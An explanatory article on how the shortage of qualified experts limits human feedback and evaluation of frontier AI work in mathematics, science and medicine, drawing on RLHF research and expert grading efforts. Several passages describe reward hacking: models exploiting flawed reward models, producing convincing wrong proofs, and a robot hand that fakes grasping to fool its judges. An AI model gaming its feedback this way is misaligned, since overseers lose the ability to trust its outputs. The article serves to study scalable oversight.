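# How the shortage of qualified experts limits human feedback on frontier AI tasks

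## Why does human feedback on hard tasks need experts?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue a sentence fluently, but it may follow a question with stray facts instead of an answer. Developers next use human judgments to help shape its behaviour, in a second stage called post-training.

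Almost any careful reader can judge an AI's response to an everyday request. Frontier tasks, such as proving a new theorem or restructuring a codebase of millions of lines, are at or near the limit of what the best human specialists can do. Few people can tell whether such work is good, and checking it can take them hours or days.

### How a judgment becomes a training signal

The modern method began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs in behaviours, such as a backflip, that nobody could easily write a formula to score. Having a person score every attempt was impractical, because such programs practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a separate model,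 called a reward model, to predict the answers. It scored the program's attempts in place of a person, and the program practised to raise its score.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI, and their method became the standard one. Forty contractors wrote model answers to some prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. For other prompts, the contractors ranked several of the language model's outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers in this step, so the contractors' opinions affected it only through the reward model.

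The usual mathematics is short. The reward model gives each output a number, r, and the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a judge will prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, without checking whether the answers are true. If judges reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the best-fitting reward model gives that kind of answer a high score.

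Random mistakes do less damage than mistakes most judges share, because random ones average out over enough labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them in their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. When most judges make the same mistake, more labels only reinforce it in the reward model.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the last step, a language model trained hard against an imperfect reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the language model's earlier behaviour, which slows the drift but doesn't correct the faulty scores.

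### What a judge can supply

People can put their knowledge into training in several forms, and the forms ask different things of them.

In a demonstration, a person does the task and the model learns to imitate the result. This takes the most skill, and on a frontier task each example may require original research. A preference label, which records which of two outputs a judge found better, requires less skill. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But the label carries little information, since a judge can produce one even when both outputs are broken proofs. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct.

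A grade rates a single output, for example with a score from one to five or a verdict of correct or incorrect. Grades can show that two proofs are both invalid, whereas a preference label only records which one the judge preferred. But a judge needs a standard to grade against, and for research work that standard is most of what specialists spend years learning.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an output. A rubric for a physics question might give up to five points for stating that total energy stays constant and subtract a point or two for a common mistake. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model grades outputs against a rubric, and the score is used as the training reward. An expert can write the rubric before the model attempts the problem, and the same rubric can then be used to grade thousands of attempts. But a rubric covers only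 what its writer foresaw, and an original approach to a research problem may succeed or fail in a way that the rubric doesn't list.

Verifiable rewards come from a program instead of a human judge. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A script extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. These rewards are cheap and consistent, and developers now rely on them heavily for mathematics and programming. But they need something definite to check against, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats this dependence as fundamental. A script can confirm a number much more easily than it can determine whether a new definition is the right one, or whether the next team of engineers will be able to maintain a piece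 of software.

### A proof with one false lemma

Even an easy theorem shows what goes wrong when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the model gives two answers.

The first answer is tidy. It opens with the lemma (a smaller result that the main proof relies on) that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. It lists the values for n from 1 to 10 (43, 47, 53, 61 and so on up to 151), all of which are prime. Its conclusion is that there must be infinitely many primes because these values grow without limit. The second answer gives Euclid's argument correctly, but in one cramped paragraph with clumsy notation.

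A conscientious judge who knows no number theory will probably prefer the first answer. Checking the lemma may make the judge more confident in it, because n² + n + 41 is prime for every n up to 39. The lemma fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A number theorist can see that it's false without trying forty cases, because at n = 41 all three terms are multiples of 41, so their sum is too.

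The theorem is true, so a program that checked only the conclusion would also give the first answer full marks. Rubrics can do better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would miss. But whoever writes or applies the rubric must be able to recognise the bad step.

The judge's preference label goes into the reward model's training data. After many such labels, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with the features that favoured answers share, such as numbered lemmas, worked examples and a confident last line. Training then pushes the language model towards those features, so its wrong proofs become more convincing. This can happen without any intent to deceive. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, cites a simulated robot hand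 that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like grasping to the people judging it.

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it, and they wanted non-experts to be able to do the teaching. That is reasonable for backflips, since anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet. But judging whether a forty-page proof is correct takes skill. It may well be easier than finding the proof, but almost nobody can do it.

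In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), a former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, described the general problem as telling good outputs from bad without access to the right answers. Leike said developers could still pay ordinary raters to make most of these judgments, but eventually would not be able to. Hiring people with more expertise also has a limit: "At some point we just won't have humans that we can pay". This worry motivates much of the research on scalable oversight, which uses AI help or structured procedures so that people can supervise work they could not judge unaided.

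### Who counts as a qualified judge

A qualified judge is a person who can tell good work from bad on a given task more reliably than an informed outsider could in the time allowed. This definition is more useful than one based on credentials, because the number of people with, for instance, a doctorate in mathematics is easy to look up but much too large.

Suppose a widely published number theorist is asked to check a new proof in operator algebras, a field that studies certain infinite-dimensional analogues of matrices. The number theorist can follow the logic of individual sentences and may catch a slip in an estimate. But the proof will cite a dozen results as standard, and one of them may hold only under a condition that this proof does not meet. Specialists would think to check that condition, while the number theorist would first have to learn that it exists. A doctoral student in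 operator algebras might be the better judge of this proof, even though the student couldn't assess most proofs in number theory.

Whether someone is qualified also depends on how much time they have. The number theorist could perhaps learn enough in three months to referee the proof, but not in an afternoon. A developer who pays for an afternoon of work should therefore count only the people who can do the job in that time.

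A qualified judge must be able to assess the work better than an informed outsider, meaning an intelligent, patient person with a search engine and now an AI model to consult. This standard can rise as models improve. Once models stop making crude errors, people who can catch only those errors no longer qualify, even though their knowledge hasn't changed. The number of qualified judges for a given kind of work can therefore shrink even if no expert retires.

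### Four limits inside one word

People who speak of a "ceiling" on expert feedback usually have several constraints in mind at once. There are four, and they behave differently.

One is how many people are able to judge the task at all. Training more of them takes years.

Another limit is how many qualified people are willing to give feedback. Most already have demanding jobs, and some would rather not help train AI systems, whatever the pay. Money and working conditions directly affect how many are willing, but in the short run they do little to change how many are able.

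Hard tasks also take longer to judge. Contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues answered a typical query in three to five seconds, while checking a research proof can take days. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, a single piece of human preference data costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, which pays for minutes of a person's time.

The remaining limit is the experts' accuracy. Qualified judges are more reliable than outsiders but far from infallible. For example, a tired specialist skimming a long proof can accept a false lemma.

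A hypothetical example shows how these limits combine. Suppose 200 people in the world can judge a certain kind of proof, one in ten agrees to do it, each gives five hours a week, and a verdict takes ten hours. The developer gets ten verdicts a week. If judges are right four times in five, about eight of those verdicts are correct, but the developer can't tell which ones. Doubling the number of willing judges or halving the reading time would double the number of verdicts without making each one more reliable. Getting a second opinion on every proof might improve reliability, but it would halve the number of proofs judged.

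### Training and evaluation need different amounts

Developers use the same experts to train models and to evaluate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection", which is used in training, among the jobs of the workers the company engages through data platforms, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Evaluation measures what the trained model can do and needs far fewer judgments than training does.

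Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for their demonstrations and 33,000 for their rankings. If each ranking took an assumed five minutes, the rankings would take 2,750 hours, or less than two working weeks for each of forty contractors. If each took ten hours, the total would be 330,000 hours, and the twenty willing specialists in the example above would need more than sixty years. Specialised training may need far fewer labels, but the gap is so wide that developers cannot extend the usual method to research work just by paying raters more.

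Evaluation needs less expert time. A test of 100 problems, each graded correct or incorrect, estimates a model's success rate to within about ten percentage points. At ten hours per grade, grading the test takes 1,000 hours, which the same twenty specialists could finish in ten weeks.

Both kinds of verdict also go out of date. Lambert stresses that preference labels work best on outputs from the model now in training or a close relative, so a label that arrives months late may describe a model that nobody is training any more. For evaluations, people have to grade each new model afresh unless the grading can be automated.

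Evaluation requires more accurate grading than training does, however. Training a reward model on thousands of labels can average out random mistakes, but a few mistakes can noticeably change the score on a test of 100 problems. Shared blind spots are worse because they bias the score in one direction. If all the graders miss the same kind of false lemma, the model's score will be too high, and a test of 10,000 problems would overstate it just as much.

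## How many people can judge research-level mathematics?

Nobody keeps a register of the people who can check a new proof in a given subject, so an estimate has to start with the whole profession and narrow it down. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the academic research community in the United States at roughly 8,000 people. The worldwide total might be ten times that, or 80,000, but the factor of ten is a guess.

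Only a small fraction of them work on any one subject. Journals and databases sort papers by the Mathematics Subject Classification, which has 63 top-level headings, such as number theory and functional analysis. An even spread would put about 1,300 people under each heading. Even a single heading is much too broad, since functional analysis includes both operator algebras and the theory of Banach spaces. If one in ten people in the field knows the techniques a particular proof relies on, and one in ten of those is free and willing to judge it when someone needs a verdict, about 13 people are left.

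| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic research mathematicians in the US | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Braverman |
| Research mathematicians worldwide | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | Assumption: 5, 10 or 15 times the US figure |
| Those in the field | 630 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 63 subject headings; assumes an even spread |
| Those who know the techniques | 30 | 130 | 380 | Assumption: 1 in 20, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 |
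| Those free and willing | 2 | 13 | 76 | Assumption: 1 in 20, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 |

Most of the gap between 2 and 76 comes from the last two steps, which are pure assumption. Some subjects also have far more researchers than others, and good doctoral students should be counted, but even the total in the generous column is below a hundred.

The people best qualified to judge a proof may be too busy to read it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes proving a theorem in quantum information in 2016 and leaving open a stronger version, which remained a favourite problem of his. When OpenAI had a proof of the stronger version, Lijie Chen sent a write-up to Yuen and a couple of others. When the result became public a couple of days later, Yuen had been too busy to look at the write-up and presumed that the proof was correct.

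### How First Proof recruited its referees

The best evidence on the smallest pools of qualified judges comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that research mathematicians have solved but not yet published. It has run three batches of ten problems in 2026.

The February batch had no referees. The organisers posted the problems, let anyone work on them for a week, then released the human solutions and left the discussion to a message board. They soon found that some of the AI-generated proofs were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, and Nature reported that the organisers never officially verified the results. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts, warning in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

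For the June batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked each problem's author to list mathematicians who could grade solutions to it. They needed several rounds of invitations to recruit three referees per problem, 30 in all, even though conditions were close to the best anyone could hope for. The people who knew the subject best had drawn up the lists, the job took two days at Harvard, the organisers offered modest research funding, and the client was a non-profit run by fellow mathematicians. However, the organisers stopped at three, so we don't know how many more would have accepted, and a meeting in Massachusetts presumably put off some people who would have read a proof at home.

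The judging of Problem 2 suggests how few experts there are in such fields. The problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, who set it, had proved a few years earlier. Three of the AI solutions adapted Schwartz's published argument, and one cited two older papers but not his. A referee called the omission "pretty shocking" and referred to the missing paper as "mine", so Schwartz was evidently also one of the judges.

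### Two days of grading

The referees met on 4 and 5 June to grade 39 solutions from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. A technical fault prevented one harness from returning a fortieth solution. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgments.

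Referees chose from four grades. A solution was essentially flawless if a referee's only objections were to its style. It needed minor revisions if it had a few errors that the writer could easily correct, and major revisions if it had a flaw in how it carried out its strategy that would take significant work to repair. Referees were to reject a solution if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

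Some referees asked where the boundaries lay. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors said the revisions were minor if the referee was so confident that a mathematician with the right background could fix the problem that nobody would need to review the fix. This is a practical way to separate minor from major revisions when experts are scarce, because it identifies which solutions somebody will have to read a second time. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

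In their final decisions, the editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, found that 12 needed minor revisions and three needed major revisions, and rejected 19. If the top two grades count as a pass, seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

Many of the rejected solutions had flaws that would have been hard for someone outside the field to see. One system claimed a complete proof for a problem about a randomly driven heat equation. Its argument needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited gives the property only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set. The editors noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. In another case, two systems relied on lemmas that they wrongly attributed to published papers. Anyone could have found this mistake by looking up the citations, but it took specialist referees to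 point out that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would already settle an open conjecture.

Some bad proofs are easier to judge. One rejected solution to a geometry problem stated two false inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted them by noticing that the two sides of each grow at different rates when the shapes are enlarged.

Most of the disagreements Abouzaid and colleagues describe were between neighbouring grades. One referee wanted minor revisions to a solution in computability theory because some passages were hard to understand, while another thought the proof essentially flawless. The editors chose minor revisions. All three referees of a proof about von Neumann algebras recommended major revisions, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection because the proof cited a paper for its main technical step without showing how to apply that paper's result.

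The hardest case was a solution in matroid theory, which generalises the idea of independence in linear algebra. The solution relied on a fact for which it cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. To grade the solution properly, the referees had to do some research of their own. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of their time looking for a proof, but came up with only some ideas and no quick repair. They debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions, and the editors then rejected it.

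### What a verdict costs in expert time

Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 referee-days per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so they wrote between 78 and 117 reports, and each report took about half to three quarters of a day on average.

These figures leave out a lot of work. The editors had to read the reports and reach a verdict, and grading as a whole ran until 8 June. A separate expert had already refereed each human solution, and the problem authors gave quick opinions on how intricate the AI solutions were. The figures also count days of attendance, so they include any breaks and exclude any work done in the evenings.

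The conditions also made judging easier. The AI solutions could be at most 12 pages long, and each referee could learn one problem and then read several attempts at it. A mathematician had already found a proof of eight pages or fewer for every problem, and the referees' comments often compare the AI's approach with the human one. A judge of a real discovery has no such proof to compare it with. Judging each solution would probably cost more if a model were working on open problems.

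The October batch had a similar design. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade five systems on ten problems. This time the human proofs could run to 12 pages, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). If every system had answered every problem, the reviewers would have had 1.2 referee-days for each of the 50 solutions.

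The actual number of solutions was lower, at about 45, because Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank. That works out to about 1.3 referee-days per solution. The organisers had introduced negative marks to discourage systems from submitting answers to problems they could not solve. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a blank scored zero, and a submission counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Each problem a system leaves blank gives the referees one fewer solution to read.

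The best harness, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in computing, down from $117 for OpenAI's entry in June. Each answer therefore cost less than four dollars to produce, but judging it took more than a day of specialists' time. Specialists have to judge wrong answers too. Humanize, a system built on an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 to run and solved nothing, and the organisers had still committed two or three referees to each of its submissions.

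Proofs at university level take far less time to grade. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, recruited 48 people to grade AI-written proofs so that they could test AI judges against the human grades. Five models attempted 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The evaluators spent over 1,000 hours on them, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements, so one reading may have taken under half an hour. In that time an evaluator scored the proof, justified the score in writing and marked the errors on the proof itself.

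Judging a solution in First Proof's June batch took 12 hours of expert time, assuming eight-hour days, about 16 times as long as judging a proof in *QEDBENCH*. Judges are also easier to find for university-level mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues matched evaluators to areas in which they had published, but the problems came from textbooks and qualifying examinations, and most doctoral students in mathematics have to learn that material. A developer can hire dozens of people to judge a proof from a graduate algebra course. But for a proof about properly proximal von Neumann algebras, one First Proof referee wrote that only a "limited number of experts" could even understand what the AI had written.

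### More papers than before

Mathematicians already referee one another's work for journals without pay. AI developers would want to hire from this same pool of people, and AI has given the referees more to read.

Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, reports that the number of mathematics papers posted each month on arXiv, the site where mathematicians share work before publication, rose 56% from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Two monthly figures are weak evidence of a trend, and they don't distinguish AI-written papers from work that AI merely sped up. But Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, can now use AI to generate a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem with almost no effort, and estimates that it would be feasible to produce two a day while reading them closely enough to catch all but the subtle errors.

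The number of qualified referees has not grown to match, and Craven argues that AI will make them harder to find. Editors usually choose referees they know or search for people who have recently published in the area. Editors who rely on acquaintances will leave out anyone they think mass-produces papers with AI, so the remaining experts will get all the requests. Editors who search may pick someone who used a model to produce their papers on the subject and cannot judge it at all. A publication list used to be reasonable evidence that its owner understood the field, but it is becoming less reliable as editors' need for such evidence grows.

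Craven also says that refereeing is mostly thankless, and that people do it because they want others to referee their own papers. Language models increase the number of submissions but don't referee any. That gives people less reason to referee, particularly when nobody's career depends on the paper.

This seems right about the direction, but the total amount of reading is less alarming than it sounds. If each of August's 6,307 papers took 1.5 referee-days, as a First Proof solution did, the total would be about 9,500 referee-days, or about an hour each for the month if 80,000 mathematicians shared the work equally. AI can also save referees time. Craven gives an example of harmless use in which a model finds an old paper containing nearly the lemma a mathematician needs, and then finds a counterexample to a false step. A referee could use the same help.

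But mathematicians can't share the work equally, because only those who know matroid theory can judge a paper in it. Many papers are also longer than 12 pages. The profession may have enough hours overall and still have too few readers in particular subjects. A burst of AI results in one subject could use up the time of its dozen or so available judges within a week.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

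On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. They spanned most of mathematics and reported progress on 372 open problems. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to *TechSpot*'s *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and mathematicians had only begun to review the results.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

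Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, took stock on 10 October:

| Item | Status on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI reported fully solved | 63% of 372 |
| Problems with special cases solved | A further 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Other manuscripts repaired | 14 |
| Formal statements that people had confirmed as matching the original problems | None |

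The withdrawals and repairs together affected 17 manuscripts, or about 2% of the release. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for frontier mathematics. This rate is low, but it counts only errors found within four days, so a manuscript that nobody had read counts the same as one that three specialists had read and approved.

If a result has a Lean certificate (a proof that a computer has accepted), people have much less to check, though someone must still confirm that the computer checked the right statement. More than half of the results had no complete certificate at that point, so a reader would need to follow the argument for those.

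At the First Proof rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 referee-days, or two days each from 550 specialists. The real figure is likely to be much higher. One manuscript is 199 pages long and proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis predicts none. At 1.5 days per 12 pages, refereeing it would take about 25 referee-days.

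That paper did have a formal proof, and its statement is only nine lines long, so confirming what it proves takes much less work than reading the paper. A 199-page paper also takes a long time to referee. A careful reader who started in October, in between teaching and other duties, might not have finished by early December, when Braverman was already writing about AI proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger result.

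Other manuscripts depend on one another. The release included a 62-page proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether a solution in fractions exists. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and the other about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. Nobody had confirmed either result. Someone who knows the logic of such equations could check the 62 pages but would still need help from two other sets of specialists to vouch for the theorem.

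### When one proof needs a committee

Well before AI, mathematicians had produced proofs that referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years, the referees had run out of energy, and the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005 without full certification, and Hales led a project to check every step by computer, which took until 2014.

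OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory was longer and had a smaller first review panel. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the problem was to show that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 1,147 pages. The first review committee had five members, including David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem.

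A computer had already accepted the formal proof, so the committee didn't have to follow every step. It mainly had to determine whether the theorem the computer had checked was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in the committee's statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they put the formal proof online, with part of the material still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

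The comparison showed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. An outsider who ran the proof checker would have seen a valid certificate and had no reason to suspect either fault.

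OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and by 25 November the committee had checked and reported on the first submission. Working full time between those dates, the five members would have spent about 115 working days in total, but they have other jobs, so the true figure is probably far smaller. Even so, some of the best-qualified people in the world took up to a month to settle a question that remained after a computer had checked the proof.

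By then OpenAI had sent more material for review, and other researchers had submitted their own work on the theory. Mathematicians had also complained about the committee's decision to withhold OpenAI's proofs during the review. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay for checking but said that the physics community should set the policy. They released everything that remained, marked it as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew of. They planned to recruit more experts and review the outside submissions as time permitted, but could not promise to review them all.

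## How many people can judge specialised science and medicine?

A mathematician can referee a proof by reading it and the results it cites, because they contain the whole argument. Reading is not enough to verify a scientific paper's claims about the physical world. A paper could report, clearly and with correct statistics, that a drug shrank tumours in mice, even though someone in the laboratory had mixed up the cages.

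A judge of scientific work may have to analyse the data behind it. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks that OpenAI uses to test models on realistic work in the life sciences. Just over half of the tasks come with files. In one, a model receives measurements of gene activity at spots across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to sort the spots into four groups, identify the cells that dominate each group, and recommend targeted drugs for the patient. A wrong answer could sound plausible while describing a cluster of immune cells that isn't in the sample. To notice the mistake, a judge would have to analyse the data or have the answer key.

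Judging some answers takes experience of doing the work. A written protocol for growing a delicate type of cell leaves out much of what an experienced biologist does without thinking. That biologist might see at once that an AI's version would kill the cells, while someone who had only read about cell culture would find nothing wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Humanity's Last Exam* that questions drawn from hands-on experiments are hard for outsiders to verify.

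Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. If a model proposes that blocking a protein will slow a disease, a specialist can say whether the idea is plausible, but somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether it is true.

Science and medicine have far more experts to draw on than pure mathematics. OpenAI and its partner recruited 173 scientists with doctorates to write the LifeSciBench tasks and 453 other experts to review them, while First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 referees. Whether there are enough experts to judge a question depends on how narrow it is.

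### GPQA and the outsider with a search engine

In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It was an early attempt to measure what specialists add. They hired 61 contractors who had doctorates or were working towards them. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested changes. The writer then revised the question, and another specialist answered the new version.

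Three people with similar training in other fields then tried the question. They could search the web freely but not use AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. The outsiders got 34% after half an hour of searching, about nine percentage points better than guessing among the four options. They were used to reading technical material, so a doctorate evidently doesn't qualify a person to judge work in another science, even with time to look things up. However, the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong.

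The best system in the original GPQA paper, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI had reported scores above 90% on the test's "diamond" subset, 198 questions that the specialists had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had missed.

An outsider who copied a current model's answers would score higher on GPQA than specialists did in 2023, so being able to answer its questions no longer makes anyone a qualified judge. Specialists are still useful when a question has no settled answer, or when the evidence comes from their own data and laboratory experience.

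### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, designed Humanity's Last Exam to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. Its 2,500 questions came from specialists in many fields, and it included only questions that leading models had failed to answer.

FutureHouse used one of its AI agents for searching scientific literature, along with independent specialists, to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

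One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The question is hard mainly because its official answer, oganesson, is doubtful. Oganesson is an artificial element, and scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that it would probably be a solid, that it might be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

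The review process made such mistakes easy to miss. Reviewers had to rate whether a question suited its field and was difficult enough, but they could skip fully checking the reasoning behind the answer if that would take more than five minutes. A second round of review picked out the best questions, and the organisers later invited the public to report errors. By comparison, First Proof's referees spent about 12 hours of expert time on each solution.

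The rule that models had to fail each question also concentrated the errors. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and leading models can answer 80% of the sound questions. The rule removes those 80%, but it keeps nearly all the faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. Out of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If models could answer 95% of the sound questions, the faulty ones would slightly outnumber the sound ones. Writing a hard test this way therefore takes more expert checking as models improve.

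In response, the organisers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own checks and revised their paper to report expert disagreement of 15.4% across the exam and about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health. They attributed much of the gap with FutureHouse's figure to the counting rule, since their 18% rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The measures also differed, because FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published evidence and the organisers looked for disagreement among reviewers. Even 18% is large for an answer key. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only 82% on those questions.

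Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists screened each question, several models attempted it, and internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, some only in the explanation. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where they had corrected the wording or the answer. Models had suggested some of the repairs, so part of that rise could come from corrections that happened to favour the models' own answers.

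The team could not confidently approve or repair the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam. Some relied on unstated assumptions or divided the experts, and others needed knowledge that the team didn't have. The team labelled each question with the expertise needed to resolve it. But not all 689 reflect a shortage of specialists, because the team attempted repairs in only five fields, and flagged questions from other subjects, such as the humanities, tended to go straight into this group.

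Of the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had invalid official answers. In physics, the team more often couldn't tell whether the official answers were valid, and it left roughly two-thirds or more of them undecided. A test's error rate in a field can therefore look low because nobody available could establish that its answers were wrong.

### HealthBench's 262 physicians

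Medicine has millions of practitioners, so qualified judges should be easier to find. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well models respond in conversations about health, is among the larger efforts to recruit them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading the responses. The physicians came from 26 specialties. They helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the AI grader's decisions against human judgment, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

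For that last check, physicians judged whether responses met 34 criteria that applied to many conversations, such as whether the model sent people to emergency care when it should or asked for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case (one response against one criterion).

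The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time, and two people who each said yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians' disagreement rate was therefore only about a third lower than chance would produce.

Choosing different physicians would do little to reduce the disagreement. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between the criteria explained another 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones.

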